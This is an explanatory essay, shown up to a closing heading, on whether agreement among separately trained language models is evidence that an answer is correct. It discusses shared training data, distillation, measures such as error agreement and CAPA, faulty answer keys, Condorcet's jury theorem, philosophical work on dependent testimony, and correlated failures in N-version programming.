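# Agreement among independently trained AI models as evidence of truth

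## Two explanations of why models agree

Large language models from different developers often give the same answer to the same question, and many people take that agreement as a sign that the answer is right. One explanation for the agreement is that the facts allow only one good answer, which each model has found. The other is that the models were trained with largely the same text and methods, and so have the same biases. A shared artifact is a feature of common data, architecture or training method that makes models agree whether or not the answer is true.

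Suppose that five models from five developers answer the same four-option exam question, and all five choose option B. If five human specialists had worked alone and all chosen B, most people would reasonably conclude that B was probably correct. The models' agreement may justify the same confidence, or it may justify little more than one model's answer would, and the five answers alone don't show which.

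Models agree on wrong answers too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared the majority answers of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 with those of three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 graduate-level science questions, each with four options. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. On one of these, the answer key gave B and every model chose D. Ding warns that a minority of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of these unanimous errors may be mistakes in the key.

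### What separate developers have in common

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the actual next tokens more probable, without checking whether the text is true.

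In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then on preferences, which are judgments by people or other models about which of two answers is better. Developers increasingly look to this stage for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name. When the finished model is given the exam question, it may write out some reasoning first. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and "B" is chosen either because it is the most likely token or by a random draw according to those probabilities.

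Competing developers build their models in much the same way. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that encodes each token using other tokens in the passage, and nearly all pretrain by predicting the next token. Their training text also overlaps. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, for example, both listed the web archive Common Crawl, the code-hosting site GitHub, books and Wikipedia among the sources for the first versions of their models, Llama and OLMo. Other developers' models also generate a growing share of the text that any developer collects from the web.

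Models described as "independently trained" come from separate training runs, usually at different companies, but their data may overlap heavily. For instance, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". This means Astra came from a separate run, but it doesn't show how much of Astra's training text was also used to train Claude or Gemini.

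Outsiders can't easily find out how much training data different models share. European Union law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But when an Irish research group scored 80 of these summaries in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, it found them vague and incomplete. Outsiders therefore mostly have to guess at the overlap or infer it from how the models behave.

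### Agreement in answers, in representations and in repeated samples

The five models agree in their answers. Models can also agree in their representations, the vectors of internal activations with which they encode an input. If two models both place "dog" close to "wolf" and far from "teapot", their representations are similar in that respect, even though the raw numbers differ. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, calls the comparison of outputs functional and the comparison of activations representational, and treats each as a partial view. Two models can both answer B even if their representations are quite different, and models with closely matching representations can disagree on a hard question. So even if separately trained models do converge on one representation of the world, that alone does not show that B is correct.

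It also matters whether the matching answers come from several models or from one. Self-consistency is the practice of sampling one model many times and taking its most frequent answer. If all fifty samples give B, they show that B dominates that model's probabilities but little more, because the same weights produce every sample and an error in them affects all fifty. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, calls similarity within one model "intra-model repetition" and similarity across models "inter-model homogeneity".

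Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, give some reason to doubt that a rival company's model is a much better check than a second sample from the same model. They had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, kept each model's top fifth, and compared the selections with passages that human readers had highlighted for their own purposes. They scored each pair of selections by the share of sentences in common, minus the share expected from sentence position and length. GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 against a second run of itself and 0.203 against Claude Opus 5. Two human readers scored 0.040 against each other.

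That pair of models is unusually close, since the median over all 153 pairs was 0.093. The models also had a common instruction while the readers had none, which must account for some of the gap between models and readers. But the older GPT-4o scored only 0.101 against itself, about half of what the two rival models scored with each other. The models' agreement cannot be explained by truth, because there is no correct list of important sentences.

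### The routes to a shared answer

The causes are easier to follow in a diagram with the world at the top, written text in the middle and the five models at the bottom. An arrow runs from the world to the text because people measure things, argue about them and write down what they find. An arrow also runs from the text to each model because the models are trained on it. If the text always matched the facts and nothing else shaped the models, the truth of B would explain why they agree on it.

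Documents on the internet constantly contradict each other, yet models trained on them tend to prefer the correct answer. Part of the reason may be that wrong answers differ from one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives the arithmetic while criticizing a common way of measuring the effect. Suppose half the documents give the right answer and the other half are split equally among N different wrong ones. A model that merely reproduces those frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N, so the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one once N is at least two. This advantage disappears if all the wrong documents make the same error. In the paper's experiments, when one coherent false rule replaced the varied errors, the models mostly showed no preference for the truth, whatever their size. They did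 prefer the truth to one false rule that was built differently, and the paper does not establish why.

The text can also make models agree on its own, apart from any fact behind it. This is clearest when a request has no true answer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models made by three companies, and 604 of them compared time to a river. No fact about time makes it more like a river than a glacier, but the comparison is common in English writing, so shared text is the likely explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues criticize the claim that models have become a hive mind, and one of their objections is that nobody collected metaphors from people for comparison, many of whom would presumably also choose a river.

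Shared information can also lead models to make similar errors on questions that have a correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that correlation doesn't require a flaw in the models, because a truly unexpected outcome makes all well-informed forecasters wrong in the same direction. The gap between the models and human forecasters is harder to explain this way.

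Common design affects models' answers independently of the text. Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions and found that gpt-4.1 and the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, both from the same developer, chose option D only about 15 or 16 per cent of the time, whatever answer was there. If models from five developers all leaned towards option B in a similar way, they would choose it together regardless of its content.

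*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives broader evidence of the same influence. It measured error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Error agreement averaged 42 per cent among 349 models on a public leaderboard. It was about 8 percentage points higher for models with the same architecture and about 7 points higher for models from the same developer. These are associations, and models that share an architecture often have other things in common. Design alone seems to do little to make models' representations agree. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the direction from one input to another is the same in two models, and untrained networks scored close to zero.

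The remaining arrows run from model to model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make small versions of their own large models, and some apparently use it on their rivals' models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns that month. If one of the five models learned its answer from another, the panel has at most four independent answers.

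Such links need not be public. On a second leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found a Google model and a model from the company Writer that were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

Models can also agree for two trivial reasons, chance and easy questions, and any raw count of agreement includes both. Five models that guess evenly among four options will all pick the same one once in 256 questions, and will all pick B once in 1,024. If each guesser picks B 40 per cent of the time, all five will pick it about once in a hundred questions. Easy questions produce far more agreement. Five models that are each right 95 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will all be right on 77 per cent of questions. Kim and colleagues therefore looked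 at the cases where both models were wrong, because in the other cases competence alone produces agreement.

### If the answer had been false

Both explanations can hold at once, because an answer can reach the models through common data and be in that data because it is true. For example, gold melts at 1,064 °C. Handbooks, encyclopedias and school websites repeat the figure, every developer's collection of web text contains it, and five models will give it. Shared data fully explain that agreement, but so does the actual melting point, because the handbooks print what people measured. If gold melted at 900 °C, the handbooks would have printed that figure and the models would have agreed on it.

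Compare the old claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Writers were repeating it in print decades before anyone flew in space, so they cannot have been passing on an observation, and they would have written the same sentence whichever way the fact turned out. Models that had learned only from those writers would agree on the claim just as firmly as they agree on gold. (Corrections are by now so common that current models are unlikely to fall for this one.)

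The models learned both answers from shared data. The two cases differ in whether the models would still have agreed on the answer if it were false, not in how much data they shared. They would have agreed anyway about the Wall, but not about gold.

Philosophers have asked the same question about human testimony. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a logic exam in which Chad blindly copies Beth's answer. Chad would have written the same thing if Beth had been wrong, so his agreement adds nothing to hers. Agreement can also add nothing without copying. In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90 per cent of the time and impossible to misapply. Even if they have never met, their unanimous verdict warrants only 90 per cent confidence, the same as one person's verdict.

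If five models have in effect all learned from one handbook, their agreement is only as good evidence as the handbook alone. For the melting point of gold, that is still strong evidence. Five models provide more evidence than one only if their mistakes have some chance of differing. The strictest form of this requirement is conditional independence, which means that once the correct answer is fixed, one model's answer gives no further information about another's.

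Nobody can rerun history with a different melting point, and for a theorem it is unclear what it would mean for the answer to have been false. In practice one has to ask how often these models are wrong together when they are wrong on questions of this kind. Kim and colleagues made such a count for 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong options at random.

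## Measuring agreement beyond chance and accuracy

Accurate models agree often simply because they both give the right answer, so a raw agreement rate means little unless the models' accuracy is known. Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of questions would be expected to agree on about 80 per cent, even if their mistakes were unrelated. The same agreement rate would be very surprising for two unrelated models that are each right only half the time. Researchers have devised several measures that adjust for accuracy, all of which need an answer key.

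### Three measures and what each leaves out

Error consistency measures how far two models are right and wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trace it to a 2020 comparison of image classifiers with people. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on a share a₁a₂ of the questions and both be wrong on a share (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). The measure compares the sum of these shares with the share of questions on which the models really were both right or both wrong:

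expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means the overlap is what unrelated models would show, and a score of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions. The measure leaves out which wrong answers the models give, so two models that miss the same twenty questions score 1 even if their wrong answers never match.

Error agreement, which Kim and colleagues used, covers only the questions that both models get wrong:

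error agreement = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both get wrong

When two models both answer a question wrong, they would be expected to choose the same wrong answer 1/(n − 1) of the time if they picked at random among the wrong options, where n is the total number of options. With four options, that is a third of the time. This rate does not reflect how often the models fail together, so a pair with ten joint failures in a thousand questions can score the same as a pair with three hundred.

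Goel and colleagues devised a third measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), to study what happens when models grade or train other models. It uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for option A, does the same for every other option, and adds up the products. The total is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities, and its average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement depends on p₁ and p₂, the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option:

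expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

When only the models' chosen answers are available, each chosen option gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0, so p₁ and p₂ are the models' accuracies.

Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions right. If they are unrelated, both will be right on 64 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 4 per cent, and a third of those joint mistakes will match by chance. Their expected agreement is therefore 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. This means their agreement is about 31 per cent of the way from the level expected of unrelated models to complete agreement.

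CAPA counts agreement on right answers and agreement on wrong ones together, so pairs with very different mixes of the two can have the same score. Each row of the table below describes a pair of models that answered 100 four-option questions. All the models are 80 per cent accurate, and every pair agrees on 76 questions and has a CAPA of 0.31.

| Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Error consistency | Error agreement |
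|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 8 | 8 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 70 | 10 | 6 | 0.38 | 60% |
| 72 | 12 | 4 | 0.50 | 33% |

The two models in the top row are seldom both wrong, but when they are, they always give the same answer. The models in the bottom row are both wrong more often, and their wrong answers match no more often than random picks would. Of the 76 answers on which each pair agrees, 8 are wrong for the top pair and 4 for the bottom pair. Error consistency is nevertheless higher for the bottom pair.

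### What the leaderboards showed

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an early study of this kind, used the recorded answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 hard multiple-choice questions, many with ten options. For each pair of models, it counted the matching answers on the questions both had missed, at least 994 per pair, and compared that count with what random picking would give. The number of matches was about three standard deviations above chance for the least similar pair and about thirteen for the median pair.

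All 37 models answered the same 160 questions wrongly. If they had picked wrong options at random, the most popular wrong answer to a question would have drawn about 23 per cent of the models. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between that figure and 100 per cent, so the models sometimes scattered among the wrong options and sometimes nearly all chose the same one.

Kim and colleagues worked on a larger scale the following year. Error agreement averaged 42 per cent on one leaderboard and 60 per cent on the other. Random picking would give only 12.7 per cent on the first, where most questions have ten options, and 33 per cent on the second. Every pair of models on the first leaderboard exceeded the baseline, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on the second.

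They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairings. A rating from 1 to 10 is seldom exactly right, so they needed a different measure here. They rated 450 of the pairings by hand, subtracted their own rating from each model's, and correlated these differences across models. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65.

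Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which features of a pair of models went with higher error agreement. On the second leaderboard, where architectures were often secret, sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points, much less than on the first. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their error agreement was about 14 points higher on the second leaderboard and 5 points higher on the first. This held after controlling for the other features, which suggests that good models' mistakes are not very independent, even when the models come from rival companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models used as judges, likewise found that errors were about as correlated between models from different providers as between models from the same provider.

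The features in the regression explained 34 per cent of the variation between pairs on the first leaderboard and 61 per cent on the second, so agreement depends a good deal on the particular pair. In the most extreme case, a Google model and a Writer model gave different wrong answers on only about four of the roughly 3,100 questions both got wrong. Two Meta models, one apparently a version of the other with vision added, gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The Google and Writer models matched even more closely, which is hard to explain without a common origin, whether or not the companies have announced one.

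Goel and colleagues found a similar trend using CAPA. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The trend was steeper for models with instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses examples of requests and good answers. This may be because developers use similar examples.

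Goel and colleagues concluded that models' mistakes are growing more alike as the models improve, and warned of blind spots common to all of them. But two models can agree on a "mistake" for reasons other than a shared artifact.

### When the answer key is wrong

On one of Bradley's questions, all 37 models chose the same answer and were scored as wrong, and 36 of the 37 did so on six other questions. Flaws in the test explain the agreement in six of these seven cases, where either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley regards such cases as exceptional and says that the key is usually right, which is plausible for the 160 questions as a group. But when all or nearly all the models give the same supposedly wrong answer, the key is the first thing to suspect.

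A few errors in the answer key can distort these measures badly, because accurate models make few real mistakes and correct answers marked wrong soon outnumber them. Suppose that the key to a four-option test is wrong on 5 per cent of questions, and that two models are unrelated. With a perfect key, their error agreement would be 33 per cent and their CAPA would be 0, whatever their accuracy. With the faulty key, the values would be as follows.

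| True accuracy of each model | Error agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.13 |
| 95% | 91% | 0.47 |

Wrong answer keys can make better models seem to make more similar mistakes, a trend like the one in both papers. They probably don't explain most of that trend, because the models in those studies were not accurate enough. Goel and colleagues measured accuracies of 41 and 51 per cent for two well-known open models on MMLU-Pro questions. For unrelated models that are right half the time on ten-option questions, error agreement rises only from 11 to 14 per cent if 5 per cent of the keys are wrong. Kim and colleagues found error agreement of 42 per cent on their ten-option leaderboard. But the problem grows as models improve, and a count of joint errors among models that score above 90 per cent means little until someone has checked the keys.

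*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checks whether bad reference answers explain the errors small models made in Fermi estimation, which means giving a rough figure for a quantity that is hard to look up. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by 5.3 per cent, so the paper concludes that bad reference answers were not the main source of error.

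The résumé ratings have a similar weakness. If the person who rated a pairing was unusually harsh, every model's rating will look too generous by the same amount, and the models' errors will correlate even if the models have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. Some of the 0.65 must come from the human raters, but measuring how much would require a second set of human ratings. Questions about past events avoid this problem because the outcome settles the answer, but a model may have read the outcome in training. When *The Oracle's Fingerprint* removed the forecasting questions that might have leaked, leaving 414 of the 568, the correlation between models' errors stayed at 0.78.

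### Tempting options and hard questions

Even with a perfect answer key, random picking is an unrealistic baseline. Test writers choose wrong options to catch likely mistakes, such as the result of a calculation with one step missing. If three quarters of the wrong answers to each question went to one tempting option, and the rest were split evenly between the other two, unrelated models would give the same answer on 59 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. That is almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found on their four-option leaderboard. They also note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models may prefer them. That preference could also produce part of the trend with accuracy.

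*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure, with models that answered a question wrongly choosing the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The paper describes these errors as shared misconceptions, often caused by an attractive wrong option. But a law student who half remembered the statute might well choose the same option. If so, the agreement comes from the question and would occur among any reasoners with partial knowledge. If instead the option is attractive because websites keep repeating it, the error is a shared artifact. Error agreement is the same in both cases, but giving the questions to people with similar overall scores or rewriting the wrong options would help to separate them.

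Models choose some options merely because of their position. Ding allowed for this when comparing gpt-4.1 with three Claude models from 2025 and 2026. He kept each model's own mix of wrong letters and shuffled them among the questions, rather than assuming that wrong answers were random. gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed, or 67 per cent, compared with 31 per cent after shuffling. The figures were 71 and 38 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The difference for Opus, based on only 12 questions, was not statistically significant. Letter preference therefore doesn't explain most of the matches, although the samples are tiny and some of the answer keys are doubtful.

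A single odd model can also make a group's errors look structured. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for sets of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together more often than their overall skill would predict. The largest pattern was a preference among answer letters. When he rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. He then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation. This left a marginal excess, which he traced to Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of near-duplicates.

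Question difficulty distorts the measures in a different way. Suppose two unrelated models are always right on the easy half of a test and right 60 per cent of the time on the hard half. Each is 80 per cent accurate overall. Their failures all fall in the hard half, so they coincide more often than the formulas expect, giving an error consistency of 0.25 and a CAPA of 0.15. Error agreement stays at 33 per cent because difficulty does not affect which wrong option a model picks. Since every real test mixes easy and hard questions, a modest positive score on error consistency or CAPA does not indicate that two models are connected.

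Question difficulty can also distort error agreement when weak models are compared with strong ones. Two weak models both miss many ordinary questions, while the questions two strong models both miss are mostly the hardest, the most misleading and those with wrong answer keys. Error agreement may therefore be higher for strong models because of which questions they miss, even if they are no more alike than weak ones. To test whether difficulty could explain the trend they found, Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models got them right. CAPA was about the same at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. The result doesn't rule out wrong answer keys, because the affected questions would collect in the hardest group, since models that answer them correctly are marked wrong.

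Tieman and Markou (2026) provide the most careful recent baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models, including GPT-5.6, questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated how tempting each question's wrong options were from how often the other 36 models matched when wrong. They then rescaled the result as CAPA does, so that 0 means no more matching than chance and tempting options would produce. Most pairs still scored above 0, typically between 0.1 and 0.2.

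This baseline is too strict if all 38 models have learned the same falsehood from the web, because the other 36 will match on it too and the calculation will attribute the match merely to a tempting wrong answer. It is also too lenient, because it uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model can still raise the score. Tieman and Markou accept that their measure mixes failing on the same questions with choosing the same wrong answer, and say that future work should separate the two.

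Their comparison between pairs is more informative than the average. They had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, then used a compression program to estimate how much structure two models' answers had in common, after allowing for how often each character appeared. The excess on the benchmarks averaged 0.167 among the pairs whose writing was most alike by this measure and 0.086 among the least alike. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference. The link with writing was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after allowing for accuracy and meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. All the pairs faced the same answer keys and tempting options, so those flaws cannot easily explain why the excess was about twice as large for some pairs as for others.

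## What independence means and how it fails

The baselines above all describe models whose mistakes are unrelated. Unrelated mistakes are valuable because a majority can outvote them. The French mathematician Condorcet showed this in 1785 with his jury theorem, which concerns a group voting between two alternatives, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem two premises:

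- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.

If both premises hold, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. Suppose each voter is right 70 per cent of the time. In a group of three, all three will be right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two will be right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. This rises to 83.7 per cent with five voters and 98.3 per cent with twenty-five.

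The voters also need to be about equally accurate. If someone who is right 90 per cent of the time is joined by two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79 per cent of the time, even if their mistakes are independent.

### The exact condition

Let X be the correct answer to a question, and let A₁ and A₂ be the answers of two models. The answers are conditionally independent if, for every possible correct answer x and every pair of answers a and b,

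P(A₁ = a and A₂ = b | X = x) = P(A₁ = a | X = x) × P(A₂ = b | X = x)

The upright bar means "given that". For a larger panel, the probability of any full set of answers must likewise equal the product of the probabilities of the individual answers.

The condition holds the correct answer fixed because competent voters' answers are normally correlated otherwise. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain this with jurors. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and two jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the defendant is guilty. The second juror votes "guilty" in half of all trials. Among trials where the first juror has voted "guilty", the figure rises to 58 per cent, because that vote makes guilt more likely. But among trials of guilty defendants, the second juror votes "guilty" 70 per cent of the time, however the first one voted.

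Separately trained models may not be conditionally independent, even if they never exchange messages, because training on the same text can lead them to make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "tempting mistake" to think that votes are independent as soon as they don't affect one another. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another, but their votes may still be correlated if they read the same newspaper.

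Disagreement is a poor sign of independence too. Two conditionally independent models that are each right 70 per cent of the time will disagree on 42 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If they never made a mistake on the same question, they would disagree on 60 per cent, but they would be strongly dependent, because an error by one would guarantee that the other was right. This kind of dependence is helpful: three models that were each wrong on a different 30 per cent of the questions would always have a correct majority. A panel works best when its members' mistakes do not coincide, so independence is a useful benchmark rather than the best possible case.

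### Evidence that every voter shares

Dietrich and Spiekermann analyse voting with diagrams of causes and effects, like the earlier one from the world through text to the models. They rely on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things don't affect each other, they are independent once all their common causes are fixed. So if the truth is the only common cause of the votes, fixing the truth makes the votes independent. Any other common cause can leave them correlated.

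In one of their examples, sunshine makes jurors lenient, so one juror's mistaken "innocent" vote is evidence that the day is sunny and that the next juror will make the same mistake. Shared evidence matters more in practice. All the jurors hear the same witnesses, and if the witnesses lie, jurors who have never met will be wrong together. A team of doctors who all read the same false negative on a pregnancy test will agree that the patient isn't pregnant. Shared training text has the same effect on language models.

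We can formally restore independence by conditioning on the shared evidence as well as the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this problem-conditional independence. But the competence premise then fails, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right on questions where the evidence is misleading.

They therefore prove a different theorem. It assumes that each voter is right with probability p, which is above one half, on easy questions and with probability 1 − p on hard ones. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions that are easy. Suppose three quarters are easy and p is 90 per cent. Each voter is then right 70 per cent of the time, as in the example for Condorcet's theorem, but adding voters helps much less, because the majority's accuracy cannot rise above 75 per cent.

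| Number of voters | Majority accuracy, independent voters | Majority accuracy, a quarter of questions misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 75.0% |

In this example, the majority is about the same size whether it is right or wrong. About 90 per cent of a large group votes for the right answer on easy questions and for the wrong answer on hard ones.

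Larger groups can even do worse. Suppose that 60 per cent of the questions are easy and each voter is right on 95 per cent of them, while on the remaining questions each voter is right 45 per cent of the time. A single voter is then right 75 per cent of the time, but the majority in a very large group is right only about 60 per cent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann acknowledge that their theorem no longer holds if its assumptions are changed in this way.

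### Gurus and followers

Voters can also depend on each other directly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. Counting the experts on each side fails if one side consists of a guru and followers who believe whatever the guru says.

For a claim the guru believes, Goldman's test compares the probability that the follower accepts it if it is true with the probability that he accepts it if it is false. If the two are equal, the follower's agreement adds no evidence to the guru's opinion. For a completely devoted follower, both are 1. A follower who repeats a random half of the guru's claims also adds nothing, because he is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one.

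Most dependence is only partial. In a standard model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. Suppose a follower copies the leader 80 per cent of the time and otherwise judges for himself, and that both are right 70 per cent of the time when they judge for themselves. On yes-or-no questions, the follower will agree with the leader 94 per cent of the time when the leader is right and 86 per cent of the time when the leader is wrong, so his agreement is weak evidence that the leader is right. His disagreement is much more informative. He disagrees only when he has judged for himself, so his disagreement counts for as much as that of someone who never copies.

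Some philosophers think that even complete followers can add evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, a follower may have chosen this guru over others because of the guru's good record, and then the follower's trust is some evidence that the guru is reliable. Jennifer Lackey similarly argues that people who accept testimony responsibly also watch for signs that it is wrong, so their acceptance can be additional evidence.

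A distilled language model resembles a partial follower, because it learns from another model's outputs but usually has pretraining of its own. Its developer presumably chose a good model to imitate, and that choice is the kind of evidence Coady describes. But the choice reflects the imitated model's general quality, which test scores measure more directly, and is very weak evidence about whether a particular answer is right.

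### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have tried to make programs fail independently. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Some engineers also wanted to use agreement for testing. They would assume that an output was correct whenever two versions produced it, so that they didn't have to work out the right answers. Two early experiments relied on this assumption and so could easily have missed an error common to both versions.

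Knight and Leveson tested for independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

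The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two tests, eight programs failed together. The joint failures often involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

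About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification.

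Programs that shared a misunderstanding did not always fail on the same tests. The cosine fault made two or more programs fail on the same test only eight times. Programs could also fail together for different reasons, because each test required 241 results and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any was wrong. Their count therefore measures error correlation but doesn't show how often a shared wrong answer would have outvoted a correct one.

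Knight and Leveson caution that their experiment used one small program and that other tasks might give different results. They add that voting may still improve reliability, though by less than independence would predict. In a later study, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in development conditions would do little to reduce correlated failures. Whether versions fail independently has become a practical question again because language models make extra versions of a program cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Versions written by one model will presumably have more in common than the students' programs did.

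### Difficulty alone correlates failures

Programs can also fail together without any shared misconception, for the same reason as the two unrelated models in the previous section that failed only on the hard half of a test. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If two programs come from programmers chosen separately at random, then for that input both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

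P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently across all inputs, the probability that both fail would be the square of their average failure rate. When some inputs are harder than others, the probability is higher, even if the programs fail independently on each input. For two programs with the same chance of failing on any given input, the increase equals the variance of that chance across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. For example, suppose two models each fail on 40 per cent of the hard half of a test and on none of the easy half, so each fails on 20 per cent of all questions. Independence across the whole test would make both wrong on 4 per cent of questions, but they are both wrong on 8 per cent, although neither influenced the other and their mistakes on any given question are independent.

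This variation in difficulty can greatly reduce the value of extra versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a program fails on average on two inputs in 10,000, and nearly all the failures occur on about 1 per cent of the inputs. If programs failed independently, five would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. When the calculation includes the variation in difficulty, it takes seventeen. In another case, 60 per cent of programmers would fail on certain inputs, and each additional program makes the majority less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee assumed the distributions of difficulty in these cases, since nobody then had good data on them.

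Eckhardt and Lee's result is closely related to Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, because in both, mistakes are independent for a particular question but correlated across questions. Correlated failures limit what a vote can achieve, whatever their cause. Difficulty is also harder to remedy than shared data, because models with entirely separate training could still fail on the same hard questions. On questions with many possible wrong answers, though, models that fail only because a question is hard may give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would be a warning that those answers are unreliable.

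### Agreement among scientific models

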